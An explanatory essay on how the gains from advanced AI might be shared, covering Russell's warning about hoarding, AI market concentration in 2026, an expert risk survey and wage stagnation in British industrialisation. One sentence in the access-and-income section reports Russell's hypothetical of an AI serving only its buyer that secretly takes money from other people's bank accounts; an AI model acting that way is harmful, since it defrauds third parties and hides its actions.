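# Preventing the hoarding of AI by small groups: how the gains from advanced AI could be shared

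## What Russell said about hoarding AI, and the economics needed to discuss it

Hoarding artificial intelligence means keeping the technology, or the income from it, within a small group when many more people could share it. People have had similar disputes over factories, telephone patents, electricity, oil and vaccines. The dispute over AI may be larger, because a handful of companies are trying to build systems that could do almost any human job. Politicians, economists and the companies themselves have proposed spreading the gains through taxes, public services, corporate pledges and public ownership.

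The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described both the potential benefits and the danger of advanced AI. He teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) asked what would happen if researchers achieved the field's original goal of general-purpose AI, which others call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Such systems could quickly learn to perform well at any task that people can do.

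### The size of the prize

Russell's goal is for everyone on Earth to have a standard of living that people in a developed country would consider respectable. He somewhat arbitrarily takes "respectable" to mean the 88th percentile in the United States. He chooses this more ordinary goal over science fiction ideas such as endless life and faster-than-light travel.

Russell gives the calculation in the notes to an earlier book, *Human Compatible* (2019). In 2016 the 88th percentile corresponded to $100,000 a year, while world GDP (the value of everything the world produces in a year) was $10,133 per person. The ratio is about 9.9, so world GDP would have to rise from $76 trillion to about $750 trillion a year. The comparison is rough, because GDP per person also includes investment and government spending, which nobody takes home as pay, but it is good enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

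The increase is $674 trillion a year. To express an endless yearly income as a single sum in today's money, economists divide it by a discount rate, the percentage by which a payment loses value for each year that it lies in the future. Russell uses 5 per cent:

$674 trillion ÷ 0.05 = $13,480 trillion, or about $13.5 quadrillion.

A fund of $13.5 quadrillion earning 5 per cent would pay out about $674 trillion every year for ever. Russell's $13.5 quadrillion would become $22.5 quadrillion at a rate of 3 per cent, and $6.7 quadrillion at 10 per cent. These figures are for an increase that arrives all at once. If the technology comes in over ten years, the 5 per cent figure drops to $9.4 quadrillion, and over twenty years to $6.8 quadrillion, because at that rate a dollar due in twenty years is worth only 38 cents now.

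In the book Russell admits that these are "made-up numbers" unless someone can explain how AI would raise living standards. His explanation is that AI would raise output per person. If ten people can manage a fleet of a thousand driverless taxis, each of them provides a hundred times as much transport as a driver does, and similar gains are possible in making the cars and mining the ore. World GDP per person already rose tenfold between 1820 and 2010, but that took a long list of inventions, from railways to satellites. Russell's second tenfold rise would need no further inventions of that sort, because general-purpose AI would apply existing ones more effectively and at greater scale.

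He made the same argument in terms of costs in an interview with getAbstract, *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*. He said the cost of a house or a pencil is the money that goes to people along the way, such as miners' wages and factory owners' profits. If people were removed from every stage, almost all of the cost would disappear.

The argument is stronger for wages than for profit, because a factory with no workers still has an owner, who will charge whatever buyers will pay unless competition or the law prevents it. So full automation could make goods cheap, but it doesn't guarantee that.

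The $750 trillion figure has a similar problem. It is a total, and it would give everyone $100,000 only if it were shared equally. If nine-tenths of the increase went to the richest 1 per cent, the other 99 per cent would gain about $9,000 each instead of about $90,000, and world GDP would be the same.

### The warning

Russell writes that in principle, "politics and economics aside", everyone could have a whole organisation of software agents and robots at their disposal, able to build bridges, improve crop yields or teach children to read. In the essay's next paragraph, he warns that corporations, elites or countries "may attempt to hoard general-purpose AI technology and its ...". He adds that economic incentives may in some circumstances slow the spread of AI-based goods and services, and that land, human attention and perhaps raw materials will become relatively more expensive. The passage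 is three sentences long and proposes no remedy.

Russell cites a 2017 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones for the point about incentives, but he doesn't spell out a mechanism. Ordinary monopoly pricing would be enough to create an incentive to hoard, even without malice. Imagine that a company owns the only good AI tutor and that teaching one more pupil costs it nothing. Ten families would pay up to $1,000 a year for the tutor, and ninety others would pay up to $50. At a price of $1,000, the company sells to ten families and takes in $10,000. At $50, it sells to all hundred and takes in $5,000. It will choose the higher price and leave the children of ninety families without a tutor.

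Three years earlier Russell had been more hopeful. If the pie is "essentially infinite", he wrote in *Human Compatible*, fighting over shares of it makes little sense, like fighting over who has the most digital copies of a newspaper. He repeated the comparison in the slides of a talk, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*. The comparison is weak because publishers charge for digital newspapers even though they are free to copy, and because running an advanced AI model takes chips and electricity, which can't be copied for free. Russell also concedes in the book that land and raw materials are finite, and that the benefits of an AI assistant depend on economic and political interests not co-opting it. The 2022 essay reuses much of this part of the book but replaces the newspaper comparison with a warning about hoarding.

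Russell's warning that a few people might hoard AI is separate from his discussion of a "golden age", which comes much later in the essay. There he asks the reader to assume that researchers know how to build AI that is provably beneficial to humans, and says that a golden age would "not necessarily" follow. His reasons concern adoption and misuse, not who gets the money. Developers might fail to agree on safe designs, a villain might deploy an unsafe one, or people might leave so much to machines that they grow feeble.

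Russell's other uses of the phrase "golden age" also concern dangers other than hoarding. In *Human Compatible* the threats to the golden age are loss of control, villains and enfeeblement. In McKinsey Global Institute's *How to ensure artificial intelligence benefits society* he speaks of "golden-age benefits" that the world would lose if it stopped developing AI. An interview in the NZ Herald presents a golden age as one of two roads, the other leading off a cliff. At a London trade show, as reported in ITPro's *AI 'golden age' at risk from misinformation*, he also said that governments must prepare for large-scale economic disruption, particularly to employment, which is closer to hoarding but not the same thing. He may come nearest to linking hoarding with the golden age in his 2021 lectures for the BBC. According to a summary, *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial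 Intelligence’*, he described the golden age as one in which everyone's living standard could rise to a respectable level, and said separately that it is silly to blame corporations for maximising profit when "we're the ones who wrote the rules". If that is what a golden age means, hoarding would prevent it, so the compressed sentence is a fair inference from his views.

Others have stated the condition outright. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla qualified Musk's forecast by saying that money will not matter in 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance". The Oxford economist Carvalho goes further than Russell. He argues that without measures to spread the benefits, inequality would far exceed anything the world has seen, and the AI-driven take-off in growth might never happen, because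 damage to the social fabric would make people less productive.

Russell returned to distribution in December 2025, in an interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). According to a published summary, the conversation covered the concentration of AI wealth and control in a few American companies, the prospect that other nations would become their "client states", and unemployment of 80 per cent, with a universal basic income or some new economic model as the response.

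### Access and income

Russell's phrase "technology and its benefits" covers both access to AI, meaning whether people can use it, and income from AI, meaning who receives the money made from it. People can have one without the other.

Wide access to AI can coexist with concentrated income from it. In another interview, Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, Russell pictures AI as a "global intelligence utility", rather like electricity, with people paying a fairly small charge to use its robots for a while. Everyone could be a customer of such a utility while a few shareholders collected all the profit. In the AI tutor example, if the company could charge each family exactly what it was willing to pay, it would teach all hundred children and take $14,500, the entire value of the tutoring.

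Income from AI can also be shared without sharing access to it. A government might keep the most capable system in a guarded data centre, sell its services and send every citizen a cheque. People would then have money but little power over the system. That matters because a monthly payment would be poor protection against a danger Russell describes. An AI that served only its buyer would be indifferent to everyone else, he says, and might find undetectable ways to take money from other people's bank accounts.

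Publishing a model's trained parameters, which makes it an "open-weight" model, improves access. But users still need compute (the chips and data centres that models run on), and whoever owns the compute can charge for it.

Even if AI makes nearly everything cheap, people will need income as well as access to AI as long as some necessities stay scarce. Free medical advice is worth having however little one earns. But Russell's point about scarcity still applies, because AI does not make more land. Someone with no wages and no assets could have a superb AI doctor, lawyer and tutor and still be unable to pay for somewhere to live.

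### Six economic terms

The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and patents. If an economy earns $100 and workers receive $60 of it, the labour share is 60 per cent. If AI then doubles the total to $200 and workers still receive $60, the labour share falls to 30 per cent, even though workers' total pay has not changed.

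In *Human Compatible* Russell says that automation generally shifts income from workers to the owners of machines, such as from housepainters to the owners of housepainting robots. He cites the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who observed that American wages and productivity rose together from 1947 to 1973, after which wages stagnated while productivity roughly doubled. The wages in Russell's chart are only those of workers who produce goods, and the gap between wages and productivity doesn't show that machines caused it. The expectation is still common. Milanovic (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, names a rising capital share as one of the main subjects of economic writing on AI, and notes that AI may also complement some kinds of labour while it replaces others.

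Income from capital has two parts. The *normal return* is the minimum an investor needs, given the risk, to make an investment. If investors can earn 5 per cent on something equally risky, nobody will build a $100 million data centre unless they expect it to bring in at least $5 million a year. Anything above the normal return is *economic rent*. If the same data centre earns $25 million a year because rivals cannot get chips, $20 million of that is rent. Rent here means more than a tenant's payment to a landlord, but land is the classic example, since a plot that becomes more valuable because everyone else has grown richer earns its owner rent without any effort. A government could in theory take all of the rent and the data centre would still be worth building, which is why several tax proposals target rent.

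*Redistribution* means taxing and transferring income after the market has paid it out. One example is a tax on AI profits that funds a universal basic income, a regular payment to every adult. Russell has doubts about both the payment and the tax. He told getAbstract that a basic income seems "an admission of failure", since it treats people as having no useful function. He told Aventine that legislators have been writing tax laws for 6,000 years and that corporations and rich individuals still outwit them.

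*Predistribution* means changing who owns assets, or what they earn, before any income is paid out. One example is giving workers shares in the company that automates their jobs. Russell's preferred remedy, making care work more valuable, is arguably another. He expects most people to end up providing services to one another, and he complained to getAbstract that parents pay $6 an hour for childcare but $125 an hour for car repair. He says this is because people know how to fix cars and train mechanics to do it, but do not know how to raise children. He thinks decades of research and training could make care work valuable enough to earn a good living. That would raise what people earn from their labour without changing who owns AI.

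A *sovereign wealth fund* is a state-owned fund that holds shares and other assets for the public. Landymore (2026), in *A Majority of Americans Now Support Seizing Wealth From AI Industry*, reports a survey in which most Americans favoured forcing AI companies to transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a public fund. If such a company paid $10 billion in dividends, the fund would receive $5 billion, the same amount that a 50 per cent tax on those dividends would raise. But the fund would also gain half of any rise in the company's value, and it might be able to vote at shareholders' meetings.

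## Who controls advanced AI in 2026

By late 2026 hundreds of millions of people use AI, but a few companies own most of what is needed to make it. The industry has four layers. Chip designers sell to the owners of data centres, who rent out computing to the developers of AI models, who sell to the makers of applications and to the public. A company with few rivals at one layer can collect economic rent from every layer that depends on it, so hoarding could occur further up the supply chain even if the market for chatbots were competitive.

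### Chips, data centres, models and applications

The clearest concentration is in chips. NVIDIA, an American company, designs most of the chips for advanced AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a brief from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, NVIDIA had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip, in 2023. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, with $107.6 billion coming from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent, so products it sold for $100 cost about $25 to make. Net profit was $65.3 billion, or 56 cents on each dollar of sales. Part of that profit is a reward for past research and risk, but a margin this large is hard to explain without rent.

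Data centres are somewhat less concentrated. The three largest cloud companies had 74 per cent of the world market in 2023, the OECD reports, and the five largest American technology firms were on course to raise their capital spending from $400 billion in 2025 to $660 billion in 2026. NVIDIA's sales suggest that smaller owners' share is growing. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, puts sales to the giant "hyperscale" operators at $60.1 billion for the quarter. Sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion.

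Model developers rent much of their computing, on a scale that few companies could finance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had annualized revenue of about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It had also signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with about half due before the end of 2030. In *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, the technology commentator Parekh (2026) puts the revenue of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at about $70 billion a year and its computing commitments at $750 billion. He values Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. Google DeepMind also builds leading models, but it belongs to Alphabet and has no separate market value.

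Ownership of AI developers is becoming a little wider. *'Cleared for Takeoff' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes share offerings by SpaceX in June, Anthropic in November and OpenAI probably in early 2027. A listing lets anyone with savings buy a stake. But Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion, according to The Information's *The Anthropic-OpenAI Valuation Gap*. A price like that already includes the profits investors expect, so most of the gain from those profits has gone to people who owned shares before the sale.

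Reliable market-share figures are hardest to find for applications. A start-up can enter this layer cheaply by building on someone else's model, but its supplier may also be its competitor. OpenAI, for example, sells ChatGPT directly to the public. Google and Microsoft have added AI to office software that people already use. The OECD warns that companies could use such bundling, along with default settings and exclusive deals, to extend their power from one layer to the next.

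### Why scale may favour a few firms

In *Concentrating intelligence*, the economists Korinek and Vipra (2025) argue that AI's costs may concentrate the market in a few firms. They explain why in a 2024 working paper with the same title. A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a general model, a smaller one to adapt it to each use, and very little each time the model answers a question. The average cost of an answer therefore falls as sales grow. The same model can plan holidays, check code and give health advice, so the developer can spread the cost of training over many markets.

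That fixed cost has risen fast. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that spending on frontier models had been growing by a factor of about 3.09 a year. At that rate, a comparable model would cost about $350 billion in 2030. Korinek and Vipra don't expect the trend to last forever, since no industry can outgrow the whole economy, but they think rising costs reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support.

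Suppose customers pay a total of $40 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and a competitive model costs $10 billion a year to train. Four developers can then cover their costs. If the cost of training rises to $30 billion and the market stays the same size, only one can. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra leave open whether it will grow faster than training costs.

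A leader also keeps its position for longer if customers find it hard to leave. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes customers that have fitted their data, working methods, security and staff training to one supplier. If switching would cost such a customer $500,000, the supplier can charge up to that much more than an equally good rival before it loses the sale. The effect is weaker for individuals, but someone who already pays a flat monthly fee for one chatbot has little reason to pay for a second.

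Korinek and Vipra's most distinctive argument is that when AI does AI research, a lab with better internal models than its competitors will make faster progress on the next version, which will then speed up its research again. Suppose one lab is six months ahead, and its models make its research 50 per cent faster, while the second lab's weaker models give it only a 25 per cent boost. In a year the leader does 18 months' worth of ordinary research and the follower does 15, so the gap grows from six months to nine. The gap grows like this only if further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Google had just announced that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so the feedback loop is no longer hypothetical, though every leading lab benefits from it.

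### The case that AI is not a natural monopoly

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), describes parts of the AI supply chain as monopolistic or oligopolistic. The fullest reply is *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, by Goldstein and Salib (2026). A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two could. Goldstein and Salib argue that high fixed costs create one only when they are large relative to the market. Their example is GPT-5, which may have cost $1 billion to train. Running ChatGPT cost perhaps $5 billion more, and OpenAI expected revenue of over $13 billion in 2025. A market like that has room for several firms to train their own models.

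The ratio looks worse now, because Anthropic's commitments to the end of 2030 come to roughly $108 billion a year, well above its revenue of $81 billion. But the comparison is inconclusive, because the commitments include computing for serving customers as well as for training, and revenue is still growing.

Goldstein and Salib put more weight on what they call fast-following. The best model is very expensive to train, but one that is nearly as good becomes cheap soon afterwards. They cite an estimate that better methods halve the cost of a given level of ability every eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model would cost $125 million two years later. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a developer that spends much less than the leader loses only a little quality. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese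 company DeepSeek published a better one, and put the cost of training it at just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure left out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure left out research too, and that anyone can now copy DeepSeek's methods.

They also doubt that a large user base gives a developer a lasting advantage. Labs now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, so good practice problems matter more than records of customers' chats. Korinek and Vipra largely agree. Goldstein and Salib add that models differ in style and strengths, so customers may be willing to pay for more than one.

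Competition between developers has grown since 2023. At the end of that year OpenAI's models, sold directly or through Microsoft, accounted for 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, according to figures in Korinek and Vipra. Anthropic was too small to list separately, but three years later it was selling more than OpenAI. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of developers offering the best quality available at some price rose from 2 to 8 over about three years, and most stayed in that group for only a few months.

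Goldstein and Salib's case is weaker on who ends up with the money. They limit it to the market for models and concede that chips and cloud computing look much more concentrated. None of their main points addresses the research feedback loop, which could make followers slower to catch up even as the cost of copying falls.

They illustrate their view with a scenario for 2045, in which world GDP has reached $672 trillion and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profits to 1 per cent of sales, or $100 billion each, and nearly all the benefit goes to others. Investors seem to expect higher profits. If they want a return of 10 per cent a year and receive no dividends before 2045, a company worth $1.2 trillion today must be worth about $7.3 trillion by then. A profit of $100 billion would be only 1.4 per cent of that value. Either today's shareholders are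 paying far too much, or the leading developers will earn much more than they do in the scenario.

Goldstein and Salib think governments should do "nothing, at least for now", even if the market turned out to be a natural monopoly. They argue that a few months of high profit reward a lab for advancing the technology, and that rivals soon catch up and compete the profit away. This argument depends on rivals staying close behind the leading lab.

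### How many people can use AI, and at what price

Far more people have access to AI than own it. Goldstein and Salib note that ChatGPT alone had over 900 million weekly users in February 2026, or about one person in nine worldwide. Most people who use AI every day pay nothing for it, according to Parekh.

Prices for paying customers have fallen too. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 at $1.25 per million tokens of input, compared with $10 for its earlier model o3. The OECD calculates that the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026.

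A lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use many more tokens than chatbots. If the price falls by 80 per cent and a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much as before. The OECD expects large productivity gains to come from this heavier use, so a free chatbot may give people only a small part of what AI can do. Language also limits access, since most models still leave out many languages and perform markedly worse in others than in English.

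Open-weight models are the strongest evidence against hoarding, because nobody needs the developer's permission to run them. Goldstein and Salib put them about six months behind the best closed models, based on sources from 2024 and 2025. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. These comparisons include only publicly available models. The leading labs also have stronger unreleased models, so open-weight models are further behind the most capable AI than the comparisons show.

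Open release also depends on the developer's interests. Korinek and Vipra argue that Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it had started late and could only matter in the market by distributing them for free. Meta also earned its money from advertising, so free models did not undercut its sales. Its licence still excluded companies with 700 million or more monthly users. A developer that catches up with the leaders may see less reason to give its work away. NVIDIA can profit from free models as well as expensive ones because both need chips. According to secwatch.observer, it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

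### Keeping the strongest models inside the labs

Some of the most capable AI is not for sale. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

The safety case for withholding a model is that the same skills serve attackers and defenders. A model that finds software flaws faster than people can would help a company repair its systems and a criminal break into them. While a lab runs the model on its own computers, it can block dangerous requests, ban users or withdraw the model altogether. It loses these options once it publishes the parameters, and its filters are of little use if they don't work on the day of release. A lab that withholds a model also loses sales, which makes withholding an odd choice for a company that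 wants only to profit from its customers.

But a lab can benefit from a model without selling it. If the research feedback loop is strong, the most valuable use of a new model may be to build the next one. Amodei's partial answer is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The pause on general release has no fixed end, however, so Anthropic's own researchers could have a model for months before the public does. Amodei has also proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a much stronger model to help build its successor. This would limit the advantage more, because it would last longer and bind every frontier lab.

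Selective release can also give some companies an advantage over others. OpenAI gave several companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra say this put them ahead of their competitors. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models could favour large incumbents in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. Yet a lab that wants to give cyber defenders access first would probably choose many of these incumbents, since they run the systems that most need protection.

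Korinek and Vipra suggest that competition policy could counter the feedback loop by giving outsiders quick access to the leading labs' best tools, though they recognise that safety concerns may prevent this. Marciniak is more concerned with who makes the decision. He argues that market power becomes private government when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively appeal against them. By that test, a lab could legitimately withhold a dangerous model if it explained its reasons and let someone outside the company review them.

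### What 272 experts thought about the concentration of power

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

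One of the risks was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which is close to Russell's idea of hoarding. Its average severity was 3.47 out of 5, almost level with the three highest-rated risks at 3.49. The experts gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual, and 11 per cent if they took practical, cost-effective countermeasures. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 per cent included this one, and only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often.

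The ranking of risks is probably more informative than the percentages, which are easy to misread. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or the collapse of democracy worldwide, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than NVIDIA's revenue in a single quarter. The panel was also gloomy about AI in general, giving 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

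The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities in AI systems and 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, and the margins of error overlap with that for power centralisation. They therefore saw the dangers that labs cite when they withhold a model as similar in size to the danger of power centralisation, which withholding may worsen. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, and technical measures alone would be unlikely to reverse that.

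## British industrialisation, when output grew faster than wages

Competition between companies does not guarantee that workers will share the gains from a new technology. The British cotton industry was fiercely competitive in the early nineteenth century and cloth became much cheaper, but the average British worker's pay rose far more slowly than output. Economists who worry about AI often cite this period as a precedent. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) named the period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists "grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners".

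### Output, wages and profits

According to Allen, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. From 1800 to 1830 the real wage did not grow. But between 1840 and 1900 it rose by 123 per cent, while output per worker rose by 90 per cent.

Allen calculated labour's share of national income by multiplying the average wage by the number of workers, and counted what remained after wages and land rent as profit. Workers' share fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share of profits rose from about 20 per cent to more than 40. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10 per cent to more than 20. Any mistake about wages or national income would distort these profit figures, but surviving business records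 show similar returns. Cotton firms earned 9 to 13 per cent around 1800, and woollen firms in the 1850s earned over 20 per cent on their buildings and machinery.

### Allen's explanation: capital was scarce

A workshop might have ten workers and ten machines, with each worker minding one machine. If a better design lets each worker mind two, five workers can run all ten machines. The owner is then short of machines but not of workers, so most of the gain goes to whoever owns machines. Once profits have paid for ten more machines, the owner needs all ten workers again, and wages can rise.

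In Allen's model, something similar happened to the whole British economy. After 1800, inventions such as mechanical spinning and the steam engine were used widely enough to affect national output. Britain needed capital for factories and for housing in the growing towns. Employers could not easily make up for a lack of capital by hiring more people. Allen puts the *elasticity of substitution* between capital and labour at about 0.2, which means that if wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital, employers use only about 2 per cent more capital per worker.

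Savings were scarce too. Workers on average saved nothing, and Allen estimates that landowners saved about 14 per cent of their income and capitalists about 20 per cent. The return on capital therefore rose, and profits grew. Because capitalists saved part of their larger profits, investment increased from about 6 per cent of national income in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s. By the middle of the century, capital was growing as fast as the new methods required, and wages began to keep pace with output. Allen fitted the model only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, but it also reproduces the timing of changes in between.

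Allen concludes that wages could not have kept pace with output earlier, because income had to shift to people who would invest it. This seems too strong given his own estimates. If capitalists saved a fifth of their income, moving £100 from wages to profits financed only £20 of investment, and the owners spent the other £80. A government could have taxed part of that £80 to build houses and sewers, financing as much investment at a lower cost to workers.

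### Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation: new work and political power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) that machines help workers only under certain conditions. Their main example is the cotton weavers. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. Weavers still worked at home on handlooms, so the abundance of cheap yarn made their labour scarce and their earnings rose sharply.

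Factory owners had installed about 2,400 power looms by 1813 and at least 100,000 by 1833. A handloom weaver's weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. By the early 1820s his weekly earnings bought little more than a third as much food as they had around 1800. Pay in the cotton factories stayed at about 120 pence a week between 1806 and 1820, although no other industry was innovating so fast.

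Weavers had benefited when machines took over spinning, but they were harmed when machines took over weaving too. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that automation generally raises wages only if it also increases employers' demand for workers in other tasks, especially new ones. Workers also need enough power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832 fewer than a tenth of British men could vote, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together. But factory owners agreed not to hire anyone who had quit a neighbouring mill. Spinners were already complaining about who owned the machines by 1780, when they told a parliamentary committee that the small jennies people used at home were "in the Hands of the Poor", while the rich owned the patented factory machines.

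Both conditions improved from about 1850. Railways, heavy industry and modern factories created jobs in design, repair and clerical work, while more men gained the vote and unions won the right to negotiate. Acemoglu and Johnson regard the direction of technology and the way factories were organised as choices, which implies that Britain could have shared the gains sooner.

Their account is therefore only partly political. In his lecture *Technology and inequality in the past and the future*, Acemoglu (2023) argued that minimum wages and collective bargaining would not have created good jobs in the decades after 1945 without new tasks for workers. By making labour more expensive, they would have given employers another reason to automate.

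### Evidence that separates the two explanations

The timing favours Allen's explanation. Real wages began to rise in the 1830s and kept pace with output from about the 1840s, but most working men could not vote until the reforms of 1867 and 1884, and unions had no secure legal status until 1871. Political rights came too late to end the pause in wage growth, though they may help to explain why wages grew faster than output after 1860. The new tasks that Acemoglu and Johnson describe fit the dates better than political rights do, since railway building took off in the 1830s.

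The best evidence for the political explanation comes from comparing counties. Until 1875, a British worker who broke an employment contract committed a crime. Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive contract enforcement*, found that after Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties where employers had prosecuted more workers. A national shortage of capital would not produce that pattern, so the law probably did hold wages down. But the finding concerns the 1870s, so it doesn't show how much of the earlier stagnation the law caused.

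Interest rates provide another test of Allen's explanation. If capital was scarce, borrowers should have paid more for it, but interest rates did not rise as profits did. Allen replies that regulation held them down, and cites evidence that one London bank rationed its loans instead of charging more. He may be right, but his explanation still lacks the support that rising rates would have given it. High profits alone can't show that capital was scarce, since employers could also have earned them by underpaying workers who had no power to object.

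Rapid population growth may explain more of the pause than politics does. When Allen ran his model without population growth, the pause disappeared, because Britain no longer had to house and equip so many extra workers. Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, used a different model, in which births and deaths respond to wages and population growth pushes wages down. They estimate that without the unusual rise in births and fall in deaths of the late eighteenth century, real wages would have grown by 1.15 per cent a year between 1780 and 1840 instead of 0.15 per cent. Over those sixty years, wages would have roughly doubled instead of rising by about 9 per cent. Crafts and Mills warn that their model ignores the effect of population on invention. Allen also points out that the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population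 growth caused stagnation only while capital was scarce.

### How much of the pause survives newer data

Historians broadly agree on how many shillings workers earned but disagree about prices, especially after 1815. Allen's figure of 12 per cent comes from Charles Feinstein, who found that real wages rose by 21 per cent between 1815 and 1851. Gregory Clark found a rise of 51 per cent over the same years.

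Much of the difference comes from how the estimates treat bread. As Acemoglu and Johnson explain, Feinstein assumed that bread and flour took about 30 per cent of a working family's budget. Clark at first used 18.5 per cent, based partly on a political pamphlet from 1734, but later dropped the pamphlet and gave bread more weight. He still calculates bread prices from wheat prices because he suspects that bakers lowered the quality of their loaves. Allen answers that the law defined a standard loaf and that records of its price survive. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, whose argument seems stronger because recorded prices are more direct evidence than a suspicion about quality.

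Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, object to estimating yearly incomes from daily wages. Historians usually multiply a day's pay by 250 working days, but nobody knows how many days people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf instead collected 6,800 payments to workers on yearly contracts, and found that incomes grew more during industrialisation than daily wages suggest. They attribute much of the gain to a longer working year, which reached well over 300 days. If a labourer's yearly income rises by 35 per cent but he works 20 per cent more days, his pay per day rises by only 12.5 per cent. Workers could therefore have kept a fairly steady share of national income even if their pay per day rose little.

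The output figures have changed as well. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated Allen's 46 per cent from the same sources and got 39 per cent. He also noted that Allen's own price index gives an 18 per cent rise in real wages, not 12 per cent. The table compares four estimates of earnings growth with the newest estimate of growth in output per worker, which is 38 per cent.

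| Source of the earnings estimate | Rise in real earnings, 1780–1840 | Earnings relative to output per worker in 1840 (1780 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | 81 |
| Allen's price index | 18% | 85 |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | 98 |
| Clark | 46.5% | 106 |

Crafts's most important objection is that the labour share depends on wages measured against the prices of what the country produces, rather than against the cost of living. Suppose a mill pays a worker 10 shillings a week and the price of cloth halves. The mill must now sell twice as much cloth to cover the wage, but a worker who spends most of it on bread and rent is little better off. The cost of living is still the right measure for the worker's welfare. Crafts finds that between 1770 and 1840 wages rose by 27 per cent relative to living costs but by 40 per cent relative to the prices of British output, nearly as much as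 output per worker, which rose by 44 per cent. Some of the benefit of the new machines went to buyers abroad, because British exports became much cheaper relative to imports.

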